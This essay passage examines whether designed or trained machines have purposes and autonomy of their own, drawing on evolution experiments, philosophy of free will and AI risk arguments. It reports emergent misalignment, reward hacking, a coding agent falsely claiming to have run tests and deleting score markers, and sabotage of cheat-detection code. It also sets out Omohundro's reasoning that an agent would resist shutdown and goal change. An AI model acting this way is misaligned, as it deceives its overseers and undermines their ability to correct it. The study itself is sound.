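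Whether self-copiers appear also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and may then jump elsewhere in the program. They could write a self-copier in it by hand, but none appeared on its own in billions of executions. Their shortest was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, and they suspect that this is too long to arise by chance. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that the rules for interpreting programs in *Computational Life* never evolve.

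| Experiment | What people specified | What nobody specified |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | The simulated computer, its 32 instructions, the reaper, the mutation rates and the ancestor | Parasites, resistance to them, hyper-parasites and cheats |
| Thompson's circuit | The chip, which settings could vary, the two tones and the score | The wiring and the physical effects it uses |
| Avida | The 26 instructions, the ancestor, and the reward for each of nine functions | The programs that perform the functions and the route to them |
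| Computational Life | The language, the length of the programs and the random pairing | The self-copying programs, and any score |

None of these products is an agent in the sense used here, since none compares the expected results of different actions. But they show that step 1 is false if "conscious designer" means someone who knows what the finished thing will be like, so the term has to mean someone who sets up the conditions.

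### How a neural network gets its weights

Neural networks are the most important products of blind search today. A network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights. People choose the form of the calculation (the architecture), the data, and a formula for how wrong the network's answers are (the objective). A procedure called gradient descent then sets the weights.

Suppose a network with two weights predicts taxi fares by multiplying the number of bags by one weight and the number of miles by the other, then adding the results. Its only training example is a two-mile trip with one bag that cost $8.

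Both weights start at 1, so the network predicts 1 + 2 = $3. That is $5 too low, and the objective, the square of the error, is 25. The next step is to work out how fast the objective changes as each weight changes. This rate is twice the error times the input that the weight multiplies:

- for bags, 2 × (3 − 8) × 1 = −10
- for miles, 2 × (3 − 8) × 2 = −20

Both rates are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error, and raising the miles weight reduces it twice as fast. Gradient descent changes each weight by a small fraction of its rate, here 0.05, in the opposite direction. The bags weight goes from 1 to 1.5 and the miles weight from 1 to 2. The prediction is now $5.50 and the squared error is 6.25. Repeating the step gives predictions of $6.75, then about $7.38, and eventually weights very close to 2 and 3, which predict $8.

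Nobody chose the weights 2 and 3, and other weights, such as 4 and 2, would fit the same trip exactly. If both weights had started at 0, the same procedure would have ended at 1.6 and 3.2. Both trained networks are exactly right on the one trip they learned from, but for three bags and one mile the first predicts $9 and the second $8, so the training example does not determine what a network will do in a new case.

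A language model is trained in the same way, but with billions of weights and an enormous amount of text, first to predict the next word or piece of a word. Its developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers, and some publish long descriptions of the character they want it to have. They are trying to specify its purposes, but only as a target for training, and they have to test the model afterwards to find out what the training produced.

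### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave an example of a disposition that nobody specified. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and gets code with a security hole and no warning. The examples did not mention ethics, politics or AI.

The model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers intended, but its answers on other subjects also changed. On eight questions the researchers had selected, such as what it would wish for, they classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, for example, and others gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o never answered these questions that way. On a wider set of questions, chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

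When the researchers used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it for a computer security class, the model did not become misaligned in this way. This suggests that the code alone was not the cause. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give a trusting user insecure code without telling them.

Later studies have partly explained this. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that training of this kind strengthened a pattern of activity inside the model, which they associated with villainous characters in its training text. A few hundred good examples were enough to largely restore the model's earlier behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) stress that some questions draw far worse answers than others. They could partly predict which ones from the models' activity while reading the questions,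 before the narrow training. They also varied the training schedule to look for a version that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better in general, and did not find a convincing one.

This suggests that the narrow training brought out something the model had already learned from human writing. If so, novelists and commenters supplied the material, but they did not intend anything for the model, and the people who did have intentions for it had not asked for this. A defender of dependence of purpose would have to say that a machine's purposes can come from people who never thought about the machine, and dependence of that kind gives its makers little protection.

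The researchers in the 2025 experiment chose bad examples on purpose. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a similar result from more ordinary training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a high score. As it learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other ways. In one test, when asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour did not appear.

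None of these models had any power over its makers, who found the problem by asking questions and could retrain or delete the model. The results count against at least the strong version of dependence of purpose, in which a machine's aims follow what its makers want.

### Whether the score smuggles in the answer

Dembski and Marks object to experiments of this kind in general, arguing that a search succeeds only because somebody has told it where to look, usually through the score, so that the designer's knowledge gets in unnoticed. Avida was an obvious target for this objection. *Evolving Complex Stuff* (2004), a post on the blog The Panda's Thumb, described computer models of evolution as a persistent problem for the intelligent design movement and presented the Avida result as the latest example.

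Dembski and Marks (2009) state the objection mathematically in *Conservation of Information in Search*. They define the "active information" of an improved search as log₂(*q*/*p*) bits, where *p* is the chance that an unaided random search finds the target in a given number of tries and *q* is the chance that the improved search does. If a search raises the chance from one in a million to one in two, its active information is log₂(500,000), or about 19 bits.

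They then argue that this information must have a source. On their assumptions, the average chance of success over all possible searches is at most *p*. So at most a fraction *p*/*q* of those searches can succeed with a chance of *q* or more, since otherwise the average would be higher than *p*. In the example, at most 2 searches in a million are that good. Finding one of them by luck is about as hard as finding the target by luck, so they conclude that whoever picked the search must have known something about the target.

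The arithmetic is correct, but averaging over all possible searches is doubtful because it treats every arrangement of good and bad designs as equally likely. In the vast majority of those arrangements, you can't learn anything about a design from its neighbours. Real problems are seldom like that. A circuit with one connection changed usually behaves a little like the original, so it makes sense to start from the best circuit so far. Thompson could rely on this without knowing what a good circuit looked like. Dembski might ask why the world is so regular, but that is a separate question from what Thompson knew.

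The objection is right about some searches. In 1986 Richard Dawkins described a program that begins with 28 random characters and evolves them into "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible strings. But each string is scored by how many of its characters match the phrase, so a program that changes one character at a time needs at most 728 changes. The target phrase is written into the score, where anyone can read it. Dawkins said the example was misleading in this respect, since evolution has no distant target.

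A program can learn to play a game well from a score that only rewards winning. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A program starts by moving at random, plays against itself many times, and makes the winner's moves a little more likely after each game. It soon learns to take everything when three or fewer stones are left. Leaving the opponent four stones then becomes a winning move, since the opponent must leave one, two or three. Leaving eight becomes a winning move for the same reason, and so on up the pile. The program ends up leaving a multiple of four whenever it can.

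The score does not include multiples of four. A person can write it without knowing the trick, and most people do not know the trick when they first meet this game. The trick does follow logically from the rules, as Dembski and Marks could reply, but theorems follow from axioms in the same way. By that reasoning, a mathematician who states the axioms would deserve credit for everything anyone proves from them.

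Active information measures how much better a search does than chance, but not whose knowledge made the difference, so it does not separate the two cases. A better test is whether the person who wrote the scoring rule could have written down the answer. Dawkins could, because he had typed the answer in, whereas Samuel could not have written down the weights that beat him at checkers.

By this test, the experiments fall at different points between the phrase and the game, with Avida somewhere in the middle. Its makers knew exactly what EQU was and could write a program for it. They also rewarded a series of easier functions leading up to it, and in a 2009 paper with Winston Ewert, Dembski and Marks argued that these rewards guided the search. EQU evolved in 0 out of 50 runs without the easier rewards, which supports their argument. Lenski and colleagues had expected the complaint that they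 had "stacked the deck", and answered that, according to evolutionary theory, complex features arise only where simpler ones are useful. This is a good defence of the experiment as a test of evolution, but it also implies that the people who wrote the reward table contributed a good deal to the result.

Thompson contributed less to the solution. He knew what output he wanted and had to learn from failure how to score partial success, but he could not have designed the circuit himself.

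Computational Life uses no score in which a designer could hide information, so the objection can apply only to the language and the odds of each byte. It has some force there, and later figures from Knierim and colleagues allow a rough measurement. Making half the bytes instructions and favouring the byte 64 cut the average search from 29 million programs to 94,000, a factor of about 300, or roughly 8 bits of active information. People who understood how a self-copier works supplied that information. But the search also succeeded when every byte was equally likely.

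The objection is right that people contribute to these searches, and sometimes contribute most of the answer, but it does not follow that a product's abilities are limited to what its makers knew. The objection is stronger when applied to a product's purposes, since people still decide what counts as success. Even then, the search optimises the score as written, which may differ from what its author intended, as Thompson found when useless circuits began to score well.

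### How much of AI development people still direct

People wrote the scoring rule in most of these cases and set up the search in all of them. A defender of step 1 can therefore fall back on the claim that a person directs the process behind every artefact. Since 2025, AI systems have taken over parts of that role.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines a language model with evolutionary search. People supply a starting program and an automatic test. The model proposes changes to the program, the test scores them, and the best versions go into the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. It also sped up part of the calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve uses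 Gemini models to propose changes, so it slightly improved the process that makes its own components.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI described in the same month, goes a step further by editing its own code. It is a coding assistant that tests each new version of itself on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its success rate on one set of problems rose from 20% to 50%. The language model inside it stayed the same, and people had chosen the problems.

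This project had a problem with its score similar to Thompson's. The assistant sometimes falsely claimed to have run tests, so the researchers introduced a score for reducing these false claims. The score relied on special markers in the record of the assistant's work, and one version got a perfect score by removing them. The researchers discovered this by reading the code. They had confined the whole system to an isolated environment, much as Ray had done.

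Company-wide figures come mainly from Anthropic. In June 2026 its *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. Outsiders cannot easily check this figure, which Anthropic reported about its own product. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, matches it, but The Decoder's, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher figure. Anthropic also cited a test in which an AI system must reproduce a published paper's results using the code and data behind it. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

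Control of software depends more on who decides what to build and who checks it than on what share of the code a machine produces. Compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, have produced nearly all machine code for decades, and nobody thinks they direct software companies.

People at Anthropic still check code that Claude writes, but they may be doing so less thoroughly. According to The Next Web, human review is now the slowest part of the process there. If a task used to take four days to write and one day to review, and Claude now writes the code in an hour, review takes up nearly all the remaining time. The only way to go much faster is to review less carefully or let a model do it. Wiener warned in 1960 that people might understand a machine too slowly for their understanding to be useful, and a reviewer with a growing queue faces a mild version of that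 problem.

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does more and more of the work while people keep choosing the direction, and The Decoder reports that the company sees itself on this path. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without people directing them. The second is compatible with step 1 of the argument from dependence if someone who only sets the direction counts as a conscious designer. The third would be compatible only if designing the first system counts as designing its successors, as Paley's watchmaker designed the hundredth watch by designing the first.

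The same essay calls for a way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development across several companies and countries, and to check that everyone complies. Anthropic argues that one company stopping alone would mainly change who was ahead. Mill owners faced the same difficulty when they had to buy power looms because their rivals had. Each company can still switch off its own models, but by Anthropic's account no company can halt AI development that way.

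## Whether being designed rules out autonomy, since 1995

Even people who rely on blind search decide some things, such as what counts as success. Some philosophers think those decisions deprive the resulting system of autonomy in the sense of self-rule, which requires an agent to act on its own values. Engineers use the word differently, and call a driverless taxi autonomous because it runs without supervision.

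Most of these philosophers want to know who deserves praise or blame. If a hypnotist makes a bank clerk empty the safe, people blame the hypnotist. A designer is a little like the hypnotist, but acts before the agent exists, and the philosophers disagree about whether the resemblance matters.

### Ann and Beth

On a non-historical account, autonomy depends only on what an agent is like now. Harry Frankfurt thought it required a good fit between a person's desires and her attitude to having them. A smoker who is happy to have her craving may meet this condition, unlike one who longs to be rid of it. On other non-historical accounts, autonomy depends on whether a person responds to good reasons, for example by quitting smoking if her doctor finds a shadow on her lung. Gudmunsen (2023) quotes Frankfurt's view that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts" in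 *Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis on whether machines could be responsible for what they do.

In 1995 Alfred Mele published an example meant to show that autonomy also depends on a person's history. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth has thought carefully about her life for years and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and then brainwashers to replace Beth's competing values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

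On a non-historical account, Ann and Beth must be equally autonomous, because they are now alike in every way relevant to that account. Mele thought Ann was autonomous and Beth was not. On his historical account, a value is not authentically someone's own if she cannot get rid of it and did not arrange this herself. If a smoker pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for cigarettes, the disgust may still be her own, because she arranged it.

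Philosophers who side with Frankfurt accept that Beth is autonomous. This is less absurd than it sounds, because the brainwashers could have wronged the woman Beth used to be even if she now runs her own life. But her approval of that life is weak evidence that she runs it, since the dean arranged the approval too.

Beth's case does not settle whether design is a kind of manipulation, because the brainwashers removed values she already had, and a new robot has none.

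### The zygote case

Mele gave a closer comparison in 2006. A goddess, Diana, lives in a deterministic universe, where the state of things at any moment and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she works out how to assemble a zygote (a fertilised egg) that will grow into a man who brings it about, and she creates it in a woman named Mary. The man, Ernie, grows up with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he thinks over whether to do the act that would bring about the event, judges that it is best, and does it.

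The argument based on this case was about free will in general and had nothing to do with machines:

1. Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. There is no relevant difference between the way Ernie comes to exist and the way an ordinary person does in a deterministic universe.
3. So in a deterministic universe, nobody acts freely or is responsible for anything.

Compatibilists, who think that people can be free and responsible even in a deterministic universe, have to reject one of the premises, and Mele thinks they should reject the first. An ordinary man's character also comes from an egg he did not choose and events he did not control. If that man is still free, it is hard to see why Ernie should be less free merely because somebody knew what his egg would lead to.

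John Martin Fischer holds this view about Ernie but agrees with Mele about Beth. According to Derk Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer's reason is that brainwashing gives an adult a way of making decisions that is not her own, whereas design at the start of life gives someone the only way he has ever had. Pereboom disagrees. In one of his examples, neuroscientists program a man called Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, which eventually leads him to commit murder. Pereboom thinks it makes no difference whether the programming happens a few seconds or forty years before the murder.

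Fischer's distinction explains why Beth, but not Ernie, has a grievance. It is less clear why the distinction should make Ernie's values more his own than Beth's are hers, since someone else chose both sets of values for a purpose.

Diana planned only one of Ernie's acts, so he might still be responsible for the rest. Mele therefore suggested a version in which she plans everything Ernie ever does, which brings his case closer to that of a robot. Anyone who thinks that people can have autonomy in a deterministic universe but designed machines cannot must accept the first premise, reject the second, and explain how a designer differs from the other causes that nobody chooses.

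### Hakli and Mäkelä's robot

In 2016 Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, applied Mele's historical account to machines. They had noticed a pattern in arguments about whether robots can be responsible. Someone names an ability that responsibility requires, such as feeling emotions, and says that robots lack it. Roboticists then promise to build it into the next model. So Hakli and Mäkelä, philosophers at the University of Helsinki, grant every such ability at the start. Their imaginary robot is conscious, has emotions, understands the consequences of its actions and keeps the values that it thinks have the best reasons behind them. They argue that it may still lack autonomy, roughly as follows:

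1. A robot does nothing, and learns nothing, without some objective, such as a score to maximise.
2. Engineers supply that objective, and the robot cannot get rid of it.
3. A value is not authentically an agent's own if the agent cannot get rid of it and did not arrange this.
4. So the robot does not act autonomously when its actions stem from that objective.

On this argument, it makes no difference if the robot learns to do things its engineers never expected, because the engineers' objective guided the learning. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son whose tyrannical father brings him up to be a soldier. The son becomes a mercenary, but after some years of killing he begins to question his values and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could change in this way.

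The second step of the argument is doubtful for machines that learn. A trained network may have picked up an aim other than raising its training score, just as people have aims other than spreading their genes. Engineers might have caused that aim, but they did not supply it in the sense of choosing it.

The second step is also in tension with the generous assumption at the start. If the soldier's son can abandon his deepest values and the robot can't, they differ in their present make-up as well as their history, so Frankfurt could agree that the robot is not autonomous. If engineers gave the robot the same ability, the second step would be false.

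People also have drives they did not choose and cannot get rid of, such as hunger and the dislike of pain. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that whether outside causes undermine autonomy depends on the kind of cause. But they also follow Mele in saying that a compelled value need not come from an agent. It is then hard to see why an engineer's objective deprives a robot of autonomy while natural selection leaves people with theirs.

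Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, extended the conclusion by arguing that a robot cannot take even part of the responsibility for what it does in a team with people. They also repeated that someone can be autonomous in a deterministic universe if her choices come from her own authentic goals. Gudmunsen points out that this does not answer Frankfurt or Fischer, who agree that determinism is no obstacle but want to know which fact about a robot's history makes its goals less authentic than a person's.

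### Design as covert manipulation

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, answers this question by distinguishing two ways designers can influence choice, limiting what someone can do and controlling how she chooses. Suppose that X wants Z to suffer, and secretly makes sure that Y can only do things that hurt Z, such as blackening Z's name or emptying Z's bank account. If Y really wants to do one of these things, Y is still responsible for doing it. But if X alters Y's mind so that Y cannot even conceive of leaving Z alone, Y is not responsible. Robert Kane called this second kind of influence covert nonconstraining control, in which the victims do what they want to do but somebody else has arranged what they want.

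Courtenage thinks that a machine gets not only its options from its design but also its aims and its picture of the world. His example is a program that identifies candidates for promotion from their faces. He does not think the machine's lack of consciousness is the obstacle, since people also blame and boycott companies, which are not conscious either.

Companies also have designers, the people who drew up their purposes and procedures. Courtenage still holds that companies can be responsible, because their decisions rest on the free choices of their human members. Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. They think a group always remains under its members' control, so blaming the group itself would be unfair.

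He makes an exception for machines whose design is weak. If people specified a machine only in very abstract terms, their influence might be slight enough for it to choose freely. This seems sensible, but a design can be weak because the makers leave the details open or because they have little effect on how the machine turns out, and these do not always go together. The researchers who trained a language model to write insecure code specified nothing about its opinions of humanity, yet changed them drastically. Many present networks are weakly designed to some extent in the first sense, but hardly any are in the second.

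### The causal source test

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed in 2017 that what matters is whether an action has its source in the agent. They compare two men, Danny and Manny, whom Tierney and Glick describe in detail in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*. Danny's parents conceive him in the usual way in 1986. Thirty years later he finds a wallet containing $500 and its owner's identity card, deliberates, and keeps the money. Manny lives exactly the same life and also keeps the money, but Diana assembled his zygote to make sure he would.

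An action may have many causes. Its causal source is the one with the strongest link to it, and a link is stronger in two ways:

- With the circumstances held fixed, it predicts what happens under a wider range of changes to the cause.
- It goes on predicting what happens under a wider range of changes to the circumstances.

Danny is the source of the action because his decision to keep the money is strongly linked to his keeping it. If he had decided to return the wallet, he would have returned it. Once he had decided to keep the money, he would have kept it whatever the weather or the colour of the wallet. His parents' evening in 1986 has a much weaker link to what he did, because any of many small differences over the next thirty years would have led to a different outcome.

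Manny's decision is linked to his action as strongly as Danny's is to his, but Diana's plan is linked to Manny's action more strongly still. If a police officer had been due to walk round the corner and deter Manny, Diana would have foreseen it and assembled the zygote a little differently. She is therefore the source of the action, and Manny is not responsible for it. This gives compatibilists a reason to reject the second premise of the zygote argument, since no one like Diana plans the actions of an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.

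Tierney and Glick object that the two kinds of strength can conflict. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The link between the assassin's decision and the murder holds under more changes to the decision itself, because he could have chosen another day or method, while the boss decided only whether to hire someone and whom. But the link between the boss's decision and the murder holds under more changes in circumstances, because an assassin with a fee to earn will try again if the victim skips dinner. Deery and Nahmias allow two people to be joint sources when their links are equally strong, but their test gives no way to weigh one kind of strength against the other. Most people would blame both men and would not need to settle which was the source.

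The test also depends on Diana's extraordinary foresight. Deery and Nahmias accept that if she could not ensure the theft, she would probably not be its source, and Manny would be as responsible as Danny. In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, they argue that determinism doesn't make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours. Engineers certainly cannot predict perfectly what their artefacts will do.

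### Gudmunsen's replies

Gudmunsen adapts the test to machines. In his version, an agent is not autonomous in doing something if another *agent's* action is the causal source of it. He limits the condition to agents partly because of an example from Tierney and Glick, in which a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. Even if the pothole were the causal source, the driver would still be responsible.

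He also drops the requirement that the designer intended the result. If Diana foresaw that carrying Ernie would change what Mary does twenty years later, and went ahead without caring about the change, she would still have manipulated Mary. So a machine's makers can undermine its autonomy through dispositions they never wanted it to have.

He concludes that design usually, but not always, rules out autonomy. Ordinary people pass the test because other people are the source of only some of their actions. Parents choose to have a child, but they are only a conduit for the processes that fix the child's genes. Evolved drives, such as the taste for sugar and salt, also make it harder for anyone else to become the main source of a person's actions. Someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth may fail the test.

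Limiting the condition to agents has an odd result. Mele imagined that Beth passes through an electrical field that happens to change her exactly as the brainwashers did. He thought she would lose her autonomy here too, while Gudmunsen accepts that she would keep it. Gudmunsen's view may fit the practice of blaming people better than the idea of self-rule. Only the brainwashing case has somebody else to blame, but Beth has equally little say over her new values in both.

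He thinks that every existing artificial system fails the test, including those that learn. This seems too quick, because whether the makers are the source depends on how one describes the action. Developers who train a model to answer questions politely have a strong link to the politeness of its answers. They have a much weaker link to its recommending a particular novel to a particular reader, which depends mostly on the reader's question and on details of the network that nobody chose. If Manny is responsible whenever Diana cannot ensure the theft, the developers' lack of foresight should count somewhat against treating them as the source.

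Gudmunsen proposes evolving autonomous machines, but not the way researchers have so far. The programs in Avida fail his test because people chose the tasks, the possible mutations and the surroundings. He wants a simulated world with changing temperatures, separate land and sea, and physics detailed enough for something like cells, so that new bodies and abilities can arise without anyone having listed them. If someone generated 10,000 such worlds and picked the one most likely to produce brains, that choice might undermine the creatures' autonomy, so he recommends picking one at random. He considers this distant but achievable.

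He wants such agents because a mind with values of its own could show people where their thinking is merely human. But the method works by removing the makers' influence, so a laboratory that followed it faithfully would have very little idea what its agents would want.

Gudmunsen's *Designing responsible agents* (2025) argues more broadly that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, though some theories make them much harder to build than others. This fits the positions above. On Frankfurt's view, only the makeup of the finished machine matters, while the causal source test also requires that its engineers not be the main source of what it does. So even philosophers who think history matters have no general reason to deny that a designed thing can be autonomous.

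### Two identical robots

Suppose two robots are identical, down to the last weight in their control networks. Engineers designed the first to guard a reservoir. The second evolved in a simulated world where guarding water helped its ancestors survive, and somebody later put it into a metal body. This coincidence is about as unlikely as Swampman, but it shows clearly where the theories differ.

On Frankfurt's view, either both robots are autonomous or neither is, because they are the same now. Fischer would probably agree, because nobody overrode an earlier self in either robot. Gudmunsen would say the first robot lacks autonomy but the second may have it, if the people who built its simulated world were not the main source of what it does. Courtenage's answer would depend on how much those people specified.

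Hakli and Mäkelä's position is harder to classify. They think the first robot lacks autonomy because it cannot get rid of the objective it started with. The second robot is just as firmly attached to guarding water, and it did not bring about that attachment itself. On Mele's account, the source of the attachment need not be an agent, so the second robot seems to lack autonomy too, even though it was evolved.

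Suppose the engineers copy the second robot's program into a third body. They might only be passing the program on, as parents do. But if they chose it from thousands of programs to guard a reservoir, they seem more like designers, and the copy may lack the autonomy that the original has.

Like Dennett's survival robot and its duplicate, all three robots will do the same thing in the same situation, so if one would lock the gates against its owners, they all would. The owners could learn a lot by testing any robot's behaviour, but not whether the robot was autonomous on a historical account.

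### A manipulated soldier

A foreign intelligence service kidnaps an army captain with no interest in politics and does to him what the dean did to Beth. He now wants above all to rule his country, approves of this desire, and cannot give it up. The service sends him back to his barracks. Five years later he has won over the officers who matter, arrested the cabinet, and put his friends in charge of the courts and the police.

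On Mele's account the captain is not autonomous, and much of the blame belongs to the people who brainwashed him. But he has still jailed the newspaper editors, and he meets Pettit's conditions for domination because he is an agent who can interfere unchecked in other people's choices and knows that he can. A defender of the argument from dependence might object that he does not really interfere *at will*, because his will is not his own, but the editors are still subject to whatever he wants, even if somebody else made him want it.

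The defender could say instead that the power belongs to the intelligence service. That is true if the service can still control the captain, for example with a code word that brings back his old values. If it can't, it is in the same position as everyone else, or a worse one. The captain might find out what the service did and be grateful, as Beth might be to the dean, but still decide that people who can turn an officer into a usurper are too dangerous to leave alone. The service may well be the causal source of his coup, but that gives it no way to remove him.

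Diana is different because, in the later version of her story, she has chosen everything Ernie will ever do, so he can't turn on her unless she planned it. Her protection comes from her foresight, so an equally powerful goddess who assembled a zygote carelessly would lack it. The makers of present AI systems are much more like the careless goddess, because they have to test a model to learn what training produced.

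Philosophers who deny that robots are autonomous do not say that people will therefore stay in control of them. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that robots come to act without continuous human control, and treat this as an important difference between robots and groups. Their 2019 paper begins with the worry that people who hand decisions to machines no longer control those decisions or know what they will be.

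A robot's inability to give up a goal, their main reason for denying that it is autonomous, could make its makers safer or put them in more danger. If the goal is to obey its makers, and the engineers have specified it correctly, the makers are better off with a robot that cannot abandon it. If the goal is bad, they cannot argue the robot out of it. The soldier's son stopped killing because he could reconsider what his father had taught him, but the captain's prisoners have to wait for someone to overthrow the captain.

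## Whether a system without desires could take power, since 2008

The brainwashed captain seized power because somebody had made him want it. Many people think machines are safe because they want nothing, and so would have no motive to rule anyone, however capable they became. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) concluded that people fear desire in a machine more than intelligence, and then asked whether a machine can want anything.

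Searle argued that a computer's motives are never real. Other writers accept that a machine can have goals but argue that it would have no urge to dominate, because that urge comes from evolution. If either view is right, the makers have some protection even if their machine is an agent and nobody can predict what it will do.

### Searle on real and apparent motives

In October 2014 Searle reviewed two books for the *New York Review of Books*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution*. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had argued that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on that risk, quotes Searle's answer at length in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). It comes to this:

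1. The danger Bostrom describes is that a machine will set out to destroy people from a malicious motive.
2. Only a conscious being can have a real motive.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So the danger is not real.

The third step rests on the Chinese room and on a distinction that The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises. Mountains exist whatever anyone thinks about them, while money exists only because people treat it as money. Searle put a computer's information in the same class as money.

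In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi complained about the review but agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know anything. He called them ordinary artefacts, no cleverer than a toaster, and said they outperform people at more and more tasks because people have rebuilt the world to suit such systems. He thought the pressing question was what these surroundings are "gradually enabling them to achieve". Searle's published reply discussed whether reality consists of information and did not address this question.

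In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts Searle's Chinese room for the sake of argument but disputes that it rules out an uprising. Searle had admitted that a program on a chip might in principle reproduce all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Häggström argues that such a duplicate would contain structures that play the role of beliefs and desires, which he calls z-beliefs and z-desires (the "z" stands for zombie). If the person it duplicates could come to want humanity dead, the duplicate could form the corresponding z-desire and act on it in the same way. He also describes a chess program that adjusts its own scoring by playing against itself and ends up favouring positions with both rooks on the c-file, though no programmer asked for that. The program will move its rooks there even if, as Searle could say, it does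 not really want to.

Hibbard (2014) makes the same point more bluntly in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, saying that the danger comes from what a machine does and that its consciousness is irrelevant.

Searle's own example supports his critics. He found it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person had programmed to kill every human they recognised. These robots would kill without having real desires, so he can only be ruling out machines that do this without anyone having intended it. His reassurance therefore depends on every dangerous aim coming from somebody's intention. But training can produce dispositions that nobody intended, as it did in the model trained on insecure code, and the Chinese room gives no reason to think that these will all be harmless.

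### Zador and LeCun on the urge to dominate

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who then led AI research at Facebook, gave a different argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, so it provides the means to pursue a goal but not the goal itself. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and among primates intelligence happened to help individuals gain rank, so people tend to assume that intelligence and ambition go together. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they did not need a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

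Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans mostly live alone. Males of both species fight over females, which suggests to Zador and LeCun that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent.

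Elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone does not produce an urge to dominate. They are less useful as evidence about the survival instinct, which elephants and orangutans certainly have. A language model also learns from an enormous amount of writing by evolved creatures, so it could pick up something like their ambitions without evolving itself.

Three scientists warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI systems might also start to evolve. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that AI wants "nothing much". Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares AI systems to domesticated animals, because designers, customers and regulators decide which systems get developed and released, and they mostly choose friendly ones. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 by natural selection. The comparison is sound as long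 as people do the choosing, but they select for what they notice and like, so a system could please its customers without being harmless.

### Goals that help with other goals

Eleven years before Zador and LeCun's article, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described how a machine might resist its makers without any such urge. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". He thought these tendencies would arise without instincts, because a system that picks actions by their results will find some actions useful whatever results it is pursuing.

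In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript he approved, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot that plays chess. Suppose that it can act in the world and predict the effects of its actions, and that it values only winning games. It will win no more games once somebody turns it off, so it will rank actions that let this happen very low. More computers would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them and no reason to care who loses them. If its makers put barriers in its way, it will treat them as problems to solve. It will also try to keep its goal from being changed. A machine that values books would not let anyone turn it into a machine that burns them, because the result would be terrible by its present values.

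Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, split this reasoning into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, such as calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping the same goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

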